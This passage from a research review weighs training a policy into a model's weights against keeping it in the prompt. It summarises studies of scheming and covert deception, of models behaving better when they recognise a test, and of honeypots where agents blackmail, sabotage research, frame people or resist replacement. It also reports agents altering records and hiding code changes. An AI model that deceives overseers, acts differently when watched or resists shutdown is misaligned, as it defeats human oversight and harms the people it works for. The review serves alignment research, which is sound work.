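| Claude Sonnet 4, policy in prompt | 90.1 | 77.8 | 56.0 |

On the worded trees, filtered distillation scored less than five points higher than the prompt. Most of the improvement on the trees came from reinforcement learning, which needs a way to mark answers automatically. A decision tree provides one, but the benefits office's illness rule would not.

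The trained model scored far higher than it had when prompted. But in the last row, a larger model with the policy in its prompt beat it by 12 points on the worded trees, though the trained model did better on the other two tasks. These results don't show whether developers should generally train a small model or prompt a capable one.

Wang and colleagues found that some of their best model's errors on the trees came from misreading the picture. In others, the model followed a condition that did not exist in the policy, or chose the right condition and made up its content. Training with one variant of TriMPI also lowered the model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers on WildGuardTest from 87% to between 75% and 77%. Putting the rules in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause this kind of lasting damage.

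### Compliance rule by rule

Wang and colleagues measured up to 93.9% fewer prompt tokens and 85.7% less time processing the prompt when the policy was removed from it. These savings come from deleting text and would be just as large if the model had learned nothing. They don't show that a trained model obeys the rules as well as a prompted one, which has to be tested for each rule.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing it in *Harness-Zero*. They studied agents that work inside a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and automatic checks. They developed a specialised harness for each of three fields: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated phone and web apps (a test called AppWorld), and working out which chemicals would react to make a given product. To transfer each harness's benefits to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, they gave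 the harness's guidance to GPT-5.6 Sol, which reviewed each step the small model proposed and replaced those that fell short of the guidance. They then trained the small model on the corrected records, and it worked without the specialised harness or the reviewer.

Average task success rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the untrained model reached with the harness still attached. The researchers then identified 28 behaviours that the harness had induced. For each one, they picked the test tasks on which the untrained model showed the behaviour with the harness but not without it, and counted how often the trained model showed it on those tasks. A selection of the results:

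| Behaviour | Field | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Write chemical structures in standard form | Chemistry | 73 of 73 (100%) |
| Check that the output file exists | Spreadsheets | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Edit the existing workbook instead of rebuilding it | Spreadsheets | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| Read the stored results of formulas | Spreadsheets | 28 of 43 (65%) |
| Put names and dates in one format before matching them | Spreadsheets | 6 of 10 (60%) |
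| Read a record again after changing it | Apps | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Fetch every page of results, not just the first | Apps | 21 of 53 (40%) |

The average rate across all 28 behaviours was 82.3%, and eight behaviours appeared every time. The lowest rate for spreadsheets was 60%, and the two lowest rates overall were for apps.

Yet judged by task success alone, the model seemed to have absorbed the apps harness better than the others. Its success rate on apps rose from 26.8% to 58.9%, well above the 48.2% with the harness attached. But an agent can break a rule and still complete the task. For example, an agent that reads only the first page of results still gets the right answer if everything it needs is on that page.

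The recovery rates may understate what the model learned. The researchers chose tasks on which the harness had produced the behaviour once, but the untrained model might not have shown it again on a second run with the harness. A rate of 65% therefore doesn't mean that training lost 35% of the behaviour. The high rates are also less certain because the counts are small. A model that passes all 16 cases could still fail up to about one such case in six, at the 95% confidence level.

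An average over cases can hide a missing rule even more easily than an average over behaviours. Suppose the benefits office tests its assistant on 1,000 claims, of which 30 are above 5,000. The assistant handles the other 970 correctly but refers only 6 of the 30. Its overall score is 97.6%, but its score on the third rule is 20%. The office would find the problem only by scoring each rule separately, on claims where that rule changes the advice. It would also need many such claims, because even 30 correct referrals out of 30 are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 referrals, all correct.

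*SIRF* (2026) describes a content moderation model whose developers kept every rule in the prompt even after training the policy into the model. When they then cut the prompt by 13%, removing only redundant wording, accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.3%, but the score at the strictest setting fell from 71.3% to 66.9%.

### Prompt caching as a cheaper alternative

A developer who mainly wants to save money can leave the rulebook in the prompt and cache it. When a model reads a prompt, it computes an internal state for each token. With prompt caching, the provider stores the states for the start of the prompt and reuses them whenever another request begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that cached input costs about a tenth of the normal rate and that caching reduces delay by up to 80%.

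Some current discounts are larger. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* prices Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 when the tokens come from the cache. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $0.40. Suppose the benefits office's rulebook has grown to 20,000 tokens, and the office handles 1,000 claims a day on Fable 5.2, never more than five minutes apart.

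| Where the rulebook is | Daily cost of the rulebook |
|---|---|
| In the prompt, without caching | $160.00 |
| In the prompt, with caching | $4.20 |
| In the weights | Nothing, after the cost of training |

The cached figure includes $0.20 to store the rulebook on the first request. Caching removes about 97% of the cost, and training could save at most another $4.20 a day. That saving would have to pay for producing the training cases, testing each rule, serving a custom model, and retraining whenever the rules changed. With caching, storing a revised rulebook costs another $0.20.

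Caching saves less for an office with little traffic. Anthropic's default cache expires five minutes after its last use, and storing text costs 25% more than ordinary input, so an office that received a claim every two hours would pay extra for a cache it never reused. OpenAI offers a cache that lasts at least 12 hours, for 2.5 times the normal input price. On GPT-6.2 Astra, reading the rulebook for ten claims within that time would cost 2.95 times the normal price of reading it once, compared with ten times without caching.

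Caching can also fail without anyone noticing. The text must match from the first token, so a timestamp at the top of the system prompt prevents reuse of everything after it. Anthropic sets a minimum length, 512 tokens for Fable 5.2, and gives no error message when a prompt is too short. The office's original three rules would be too short to cache, though they would cost almost nothing to send.

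The effect on speed is less consistent. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching the system prompt produced most of the cost savings, but cut the wait for the first token by only 13.0% for GPT-5.2 and 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Caching saves more time on longer prompts. In figures Anthropic published when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was current, it cut the wait from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt and from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds for a 100,000-token prompt. Putting the text in the weights may be no faster than caching it. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), methods that convert a 2,048-token document into a small addition to the weights had about the same wait for the first token as caching.

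Training has some advantages over caching. A cached rulebook still takes up context space and memory, which matters to companies that run models on their own hardware. Even the 13% cut in *SIRF* raised the number of requests the system could handle at once from 381 to 436. Training can also shorten the model's output. In *Harness-Zero*, the trained model wrote 29% to 76% fewer tokens per task than the untrained model did with the harness, and caching gives no discount on output tokens. Caching also doesn't help the second tool whose developer left the rules out, or a downloaded model running under someone else's prompt.

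## The case for teaching the reasons behind the rules

Suppose a claim reaches the benefits office nine days late because a flood cut off the claimant's village. The rulebook allows late claims for illness but has no rule about floods. A student model that has only copied the teacher's advice has seen the office accept late claims from sick people and reject the rest, so it will probably recommend rejection. Its training answers could also have explained the illness rule, for instance by saying that a deadline is unfair to people who couldn't meet it. That reason applies equally to the flood, so a model that had learned it might recommend excusing the delay, or at least tell the officer that the rulebook doesn't settle the case.

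On this view, imitating compliant answers teaches too little because the same answers fit many rules. The office's past claims fit "accept anything that mentions a hospital", "excuse illness" and "excuse whatever the claimant could not help". An explanation shows the student which of these the office means. Kutasov and colleagues, who make the fullest experimental case for this view, found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and got their best results by teaching the principles as well.

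The reasons behind a rule don't always determine its details. The office can explain why large claims need a senior officer, but the same explanation would fit a limit of 4,000 or 7,000 as well as 5,000. People can also apply a rule too broadly when they reason from its purpose. If the law excuses only illness, advice to excuse the flood is wrong, even if the reasoning is sensible.

Researchers also use "reasoning" to mean both applying a rule and justifying it. Applying a rule means working out that a claim for 6,200 is over the 5,000 limit, so a senior officer should see it. Justifying that rule means explaining that overpayments on large claims are hard to recover, so a second person should check them. Practice in applying rules should help a model combine the ones it has, but the model needs the justification for a case that the rulebook leaves out, such as the flood.

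### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that developers had been teaching safety rules indirectly, by having models infer the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples. This used data inefficiently and left the models with a poor sense of where the boundaries lay. OpenAI instead used a five-step process to teach its reasoning models, beginning with o1, the text of its safety specifications and to train them to reason about that text before answering.

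1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It sorted a set of requests by safety category and put the specification for the relevant category in the system prompt. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A second model, which could see the policies, judged the results, and OpenAI filtered them by its scores.
4. OpenAI removed the specifications from the system prompts and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
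5. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same judge supplying the rewards.

Steps 2 to 4 are off-policy context distillation with a filter. OpenAI trained the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. That reasoning cited the policies, so the student learned to recall them while it worked. In one published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to pay for something without the police tracing it. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law and refuses. Reflection, by contrast, removed passages that recite policy from Beam's training data.

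OpenAI reported that o1 was harder to trick than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 could reason at length before answering, so the gains may have come as much from the extra reasoning as from the specifications.

### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried the method on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short specification (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). The specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and requires the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, report violations, and refuse and escalate when it cannot comply. It allows no exceptions for unfamiliar situations or good ends.

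The researchers counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered 26 evaluations and more than 180 simulated environments, and different researchers had built them independently of the training material. This is good evidence that the effect extended beyond the training cases.

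Deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where the model might, for example, say it had fixed a user's code when it had not. OpenAI used a different method to measure this reduction, so the two results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger.

One possible explanation is that the models behaved better when they recognised a test. To check this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and inserting such remarks made them less common. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of tests, as had ordinary reinforcement learning for capability. Some of the thirtyfold fall in covert actions may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and that part would not carry over to deployment.

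At least in the abridged form that OpenAI published, the specification consists almost entirely of rules, with little about why deception is wrong. The study is therefore better evidence for training a model to apply its rules in its reasoning than for teaching it the reasons behind them.

### Compliant answers and explained answers

Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets that recommended the same conduct with different amounts of explanation. They tested each model with honeypots, which are invented situations where a model working as an agent, with tools and a strong goal, finds an unethical way to reach the goal or avoid being shut down. They scored each model by its average rate of misconduct across three situations, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, which the researchers attributed largely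 to gaps in its safety training.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on examples of good conduct in situations like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these situations, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

Next, they used their looser form of context distillation, in which Claude wrote its answers under temporary instructions in the system prompt. They tried seven sets of instructions about values, with themes such as transparency and what to do about an unjust rule. The best set combined several themes and reduced misconduct to about 3%. Increasing the training data from about 29 million to about 85 million tokens reduced misconduct to about 1%.

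In both cases the researchers kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted, so the difference lay in what else the answers contained. In one published answer written without the instructions, the assistant writes mostly about the dangers of a rival system before declining to sabotage it. In another, written with the instructions, the assistant lists its obligations, notes that changing performance data would falsify records, and proposes challenging an unfair measure through proper channels. The researchers had switched off Claude's separate thinking step, so these reasons appeared in the answer a user would read.

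### Advice on users' dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test may teach the model to pass the test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a training set in which the user has the dilemma and Claude, with no tools and nothing at stake, gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight.

In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid says that attacks now move faster than staff can approve countermeasures. Automated defences need approval if they might affect more than 10% of the network, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a figure, because the choice depends on details of the grid that it doesn't have and belongs to the people responsible for running it. It suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures by itself and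 keeping human approval for large ones. It also asks why an automated response caused a blackout in 2019.

Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The model trained on advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other situations. The production models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

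The researchers made the advice set in six steps.

1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it, for instance by making it sound more like something a person would write.
5. Claude answered, with a temporary system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution.
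6. Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

They then left out one step at a time and trained a model on each resulting training set. The table lists these ablations alongside the other training sets.

| Training set | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 compliant transcripts | 15% |
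| Answers written under the best temporary prompt | about 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Advice without step 4 (improving the user's message) | 2% |
| Advice without step 6 (rewriting the answer) | 19% |

The change from Step 4 was within the margin of error. Step 6, the rewrite, produced nearly all of the improvement. Training on the advice without the rewrite was hardly better than no training, even though Claude had already written that advice under a prompt that asked for answers that followed the constitution.

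Step 5 is plain context distillation, so this matters for context distillation in general. A teacher model with the rules in its prompt gave answers that taught the student very little until a second pass compared each answer with the text of the rules. The benefits office could do the same with little extra work. Its teacher might first write "Do not reject this claim, because illness excuses lateness". A reviewer given the illness rule and its rationale could then add that the claimant was in hospital when the deadline passed and could not file, and that a claimant who was ill but managed other paperwork that week would be a harder case.

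### Training on documents and stories

Synthetic document training uses generated articles, stories or reports that describe the rules or a model that follows them. The student model predicts the text token by token, as it did with web pages during pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues used it to give a model a full picture of the character in Claude's constitution, hoping that later training on part of that character would bring out the rest.

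To write the documents, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided each into subtypes, and drafted several documents for each subtype using the constitution as a reference. A fresh copy of Claude revised each draft, and a scoring step removed documents that conflicted with the constitution. The instructions called for some critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones. The most useful documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

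The stories supplied reasons in another form. A narrator can describe what a character thinks and feels before acting, which is hard to do in a chat. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and showed characters setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

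After training on a large set of documents and stories, the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the material was aimed at blackmail. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. The 19% isn't comparable with the 1% for the advice set because the starting rates and tests were different.

The researchers also turned the documents into questions and answers with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the questions and answers, but the two were closer on open-ended questions about values. The documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, which the researchers think suggests that the models had not fully taken on the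 character. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same difference.

Cho, Tice and colleagues tested the idea outside Anthropic in *Constitutional midtraining* (2026). They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on generated documents based on Anthropic's constitution, and compared it with a control model trained without them. They did this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training on conversations and tasks. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* reports that the constitutional models did better than the control on familiar and unfamiliar safety questions. They also blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often right after midtraining, and this gap barely changed after training on example answers and then on unrelated tasks.

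This supports Kutasov and colleagues' finding on blackmail, with a different model and team. The advantage didn't last in tests that pressured the model or made its values conflict. Understanding the reasons should help most in those situations, so the result counts against the stronger claims for the method. Cho and colleagues also didn't compare documents with example answers that taught the same content, so the gain may not depend on using documents.

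*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* suggests that fine-tuning on example answers is at least as dependable as fine-tuning on documents. Examples improved results on every alignment test in the paper, documents improved results on most of them, and combining the two often helped more than either alone.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training. On questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored alike,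 and both did at least as well as the third. On tests of agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

If stories about bad behaviour help as much as stories about good behaviour, the model can't simply be copying the behaviour it reads about. The researchers suggest that either set of stories makes alignment a more salient topic, or makes the model better at noticing a test. The documents included the AI's reasons for its choice, so including reasons was not enough. However, the documents did not describe a constitution, and the blackmail test was one of two chat tests on which the two copies of the model clearly differed, with the copy trained on good examples doing better.

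### When the examples leave the rule unclear

The strongest argument for teaching reasons is that a model can learn from them what its examples have in common. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with preferences about cheese. They first trained two copies of a small model on different documents, which attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things in one case and for American things in the other. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

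Because the chats were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. The benefits office could run the same test by writing two explanations of its illness rule. One would be that sick people can't file on time, and the other that the office wants to spare them extra stress. Both justify the same advice on past claims, but only the first would excuse a late claim caused by the flood, and only the second would excuse a claimant with a mild chronic illness who could easily have filed on time.

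Li and colleagues then applied the method to agents that learn they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Their specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement. Training on documents about the specification, then on example conversations, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Deliberative alignment without its reinforcement learning stage reduced misconduct to 48% and 14%, respectively. When the researchers increased the number of examples to 80,000, the version of Qwen3-32B trained on written reasoning alone did as well, and misconduct approached zero in both versions.

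Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect on ambiguous examples is easily disrupted. In an invented world of sea traders, their models assigned crews to voyages either by a charter that shares work fairly or by the lowest price. A model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and on examples in which both policies gave the same answer, followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the lowest price reduced this to 13%, although the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

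The researchers also tested whether documents can stand in for missing training cases. The later training examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. All the models learned the five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while for Gemma 3 27B the figures were 37% and 26%. Description alone had a smaller effect. The documents contained worked examples of the two clauses, and when the researchers replaced those with descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank in both models. In a second test, with an invented programming language, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell as training on the other rules continued.

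These results seem at odds with Kutasov and colleagues' because the rules were of different kinds. Pretraining includes a great deal of text about honesty and blackmail, so a document about the constitution can build on that. It provides no such background for a clause that breaks ties between crews by their registry rank. The office's limit of 5,000 is much more like the tie-breaking clause. An essay on why large claims need a second check might make the assistant more careful in general, but the assistant would still need training cases on both sides of the limit.

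### Reasons, answer quality and variety

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their comparison of 15% with 3% shows that something in the text of an answer matters beyond the action it recommends. The size of the training sets doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when they cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. But the temporary prompt included instructions to be open, respect rules and defer to people, as well as to think carefully. It may have changed the tone of the answers and the alternatives in them, along with the reasons.

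The final rewrite raises the same difficulty, because Claude could have added reasons, corrected bad advice, removed vague passages or made the answers fuller. The researchers say only that the step makes the answers "higher quality". Two more training sets would help separate these effects. For one, Claude would rewrite each answer for clarity and usefulness without seeing the constitution. For the other, it would keep the recommendations from the final version and delete the justifications.

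De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran something close to the second test on a small model. They trained it to give weight to animal suffering when it advised on topics such as food and pest control. Some training answers justified the advice by the animals' welfare. In others, a model had kept the recommendation but replaced that justification with ordinary practical reasons. On new questions, models trained on the welfare explanations showed more concern for animals than models trained on the practical reasons. But the judge scored expressed concern, so an answer that mentioned suffering would score higher even if its advice were the same.

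Their simplest experiment gives more reason for caution. They trained a model on mathematics answers that put the final result in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions. The percentages are averages over three training runs.

| What the training answers contained | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| The sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, then the boxed answer | 94.5% |
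| An unrelated sentence about the question belonging to a larger set | 62.5% |

De la Fuente and Conmy call the added sentence a reason, but it states the rule without justifying it. Once the model has written that it boxes its answers, it tends to do so. The unrelated sentence recovered well over half of the effect, and they have no explanation for that. Other filler sentences produced between 21.5% and 62.5%. An extra sentence can evidently change how far a habit spreads even when it is unrelated to the rule. A comparison between answers with and without reasons therefore needs a control with filler of the same length.

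Li and colleagues' best test controls for length. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. All three used the same amount of training text. Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, so more detail helps whether or not it consists of reasons. The explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful act.

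| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence that justifications have an effect that extra rules don't. The difference is large for the older model and small for the newer one, which had less room to improve. But Cho and colleagues found that including an explicit block of reasoning about the constitution in their documents made little lasting difference, although they say the reasoning may not have been precise enough.

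Variety in the training data is a third possible cause. Kutasov and colleagues took safety exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. They left the requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use for them. Reinforcement learning on the new mixture still reduced misconduct on the honeypots somewhat faster than on the original one. The added material contained no reasons for good conduct, so some of the improvement in these studies could come from training on a wider range of settings. Variety can't explain why the advice set failed without its final rewrite, because the set covered the same situations before and after the rewrite.

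On balance, the experiments provide good support for training on answers that include explanations, and weaker support for the claim that a model learns the justification and reasons from it in new cases. A developer can train on such answers without knowing whether that claim is true. The explanations may have a drawback, however. De la Fuente and Conmy found that explanations written by GPT-4.1 lowered the small model's score on a test of difficult science questions. Explanations that the small model wrote itself lowered the score less, but they also taught the behaviour less strongly.

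### The choice of test and the authors' limits

Almost all of this evidence concerns dramatic misconduct by agents. Most people would recognise the right answer in a test of whether a model blackmails an engineer, and a model could pass by becoming more cautious or more deferential to people. Such tests don't show whether the same training would help with the flood, where the difficulty is telling how far an exception extends.

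Models may also recognise the tests. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the 2025 study that introduced the blackmail scenario, Claude misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before that study was published, so the pretraining data could not have included the scenario. The models might still have recognised it as artificial, and a training set full of ethical dilemmas could plausibly make that easier.

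Results from released models are hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations built to resemble the test. It didn't do this with later models, so their scores are better evidence, although it had changed many other parts of its training by then.

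The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Their tests cover a finite set of failures, and they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models at one company, and they don't fully understand why training on documents teaches the constitution better than training on chats. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. When Anthropic later explored a wider range of simulated deployments, it found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

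## The case for keeping the rules in the prompt

Suppose the benefits office raises its referral limit from 5,000 to 6,000. If the rulebook is in the prompt, someone changes one figure and the assistant has the new limit for the next claim. An assistant that learned the rule in training keeps applying the old limit until the office has retrained and tested it.

Keeping the rules in the prompt also helps people who don't work with the model. A claimant who asks why a payment is taking so long can read the third rule exactly as the assistant received it. An appeal panel can check whether the advice follows from the rulebook. If the office stores its prompts, it has a record of which version of the rules applied on which day. A neighbouring office with a limit of 7,000 can use the same model with its own rulebook. Long prompts cost more to run, but caching can remove most of the extra cost.

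### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are guard models, which check text for violations of a policy. The developer puts a written policy in the prompt with the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the traditional method, in which developers label thousands of examples under a policy and train a classifier on the labels. Such a classifier, like a distilled student, is not given the policy itself.

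The models still needed training in how to apply policies in general. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts under a policy matched those of human experts.

OpenAI recommends keeping the rules in the prompt when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, a developer has too few examples to train one, or a well-explained label matters more than a fast one. OpenAI also relies on being able to revise policies quickly. When it launches a model, it often gives Safety Reasoner a strict policy at first, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, this kind of checking has used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

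OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write the policies. Writers can number their rules and have the model return the numbers it applied, with a sentence or two of justification. They can specify which rule takes precedence in a conflict, send unclear cases to a person, and test two versions of a definition on live traffic without retraining. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides six ready-made policies of this kind, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt, extend and translate them, because each product has its own audience and risks.

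A written rule in the prompt is also easier to debug. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote definitions of harassment (over 300 lines), hate speech and non-violent crime that were detailed enough to settle borderline cases. They had models from different companies label the same conversations, treated each disagreement as a sign that the text left something open, and revised it. The detailed definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. Using the detailed definition of non-violent crime, three models failed to agree unanimously on 84 of 1,000 conversations, compared with 301 for three human annotators using the same document. Models can agree on a wrong label, but this method gives the rule's writer a specific sentence to fix,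 which a wrong answer from a distilled model does not.

### The limits OpenAI gives

OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy. It also reports that reasoning takes time and computing power, so it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should check.

Length is also a problem. The user guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the models can handle about 10,000, and warns that each additional policy slightly reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gives a model credit for an item only if its answers are right under every policy supplied. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and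 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence for the first limit. Iris is a classifier from Reflection, the company behind Beam. It learned a policy with 14 categories of harm from about 167,000 training records and does not read the policy when it classifies content. The researchers gave other models the same policy in their prompts. The table shows F1, a score that falls when a model misses violations or flags harmless content.

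| Model | Where the policy is | F1 on users' requests | F1 on assistants' responses | Computing power per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Weights | 88.8% | 89.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Prompt | 76.5% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Prompt | 74.7% | 64.7% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Prompt | 88.5% | 80.3% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Prompt | 87.7% | 81.3% | 10.0 |

Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on it and built the test, so the comparison probably favours Iris. Even so, the two general-purpose models at the bottom nearly matched Iris on requests, which suggests that the safeguard models' low scores there do not reflect an inherent limit of prompting. On responses, Iris scored well above every other model. However, it gives only a score for each category, without reasons, and adding a fifteenth category would require new labels and more training.

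### Explanation and audit

An explanation can show that the rules support a piece of advice, or it can describe how the model arrived at that advice. Keeping the rules in the prompt helps greatly with the first, because the assistant can quote the rule word for word and anyone can check the quotation. A model trained on the rules has to recite them from memory, and Liu and colleagues' model got worse at this as it got better at its tasks.

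The prompt helps much less with the second. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include hallucinated content that doesn't reflect the policy it received. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more troubling case in LPG, a guard model that names the clause behind each verdict. LPG named the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, so an auditor who read only the citations would have concluded that it was applying the rules. Yet when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the verdict barely changed.

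One reply is that a claimant needs a justification for the decision, not an account of how the model computed it. Human officers also decide from habit and look up the rule afterwards, and the decision stands if it agrees with the rule. This is a good defence of any single piece of advice. But it gives up part of the original case, because a model that reaches the right answer without using the text may keep giving that answer after someone edits the text. The office could still check the advice against the rulebook, but it could no longer count on an edit to change the advice.

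The office can still do that checking after training the rules into the model, because it has the rulebook on file. For audit, keeping the rules in the prompt only adds that the model can quote the current text as it gives its advice, and that the office knows which text the model received.

### When removing the rule changes nothing

Putting a rule in the prompt can greatly reduce violations, though it may not eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the episodes that tested for them when it had no policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. With the policy, it also began to reject about 9% of harmless requests.

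A second study from the same group as the LPG audit found far smaller effects. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models a rule and a case and asked for a one-word verdict on whether the case complied. The cases came from 20 domains, including European data protection law, American health privacy law and Reddit's content policy. The researchers sampled 200 cases per domain, except in one that had only 146. They then left the case alone and changed the rule in three ways:

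- They deleted it.
- They swapped it for a rule from another domain.
- They negated its obligations, so that "must" became "must not". This was possible only for rules that contained "must" or "shall".

The middle columns give the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Model | Deleted | Swapped | Negated | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
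| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
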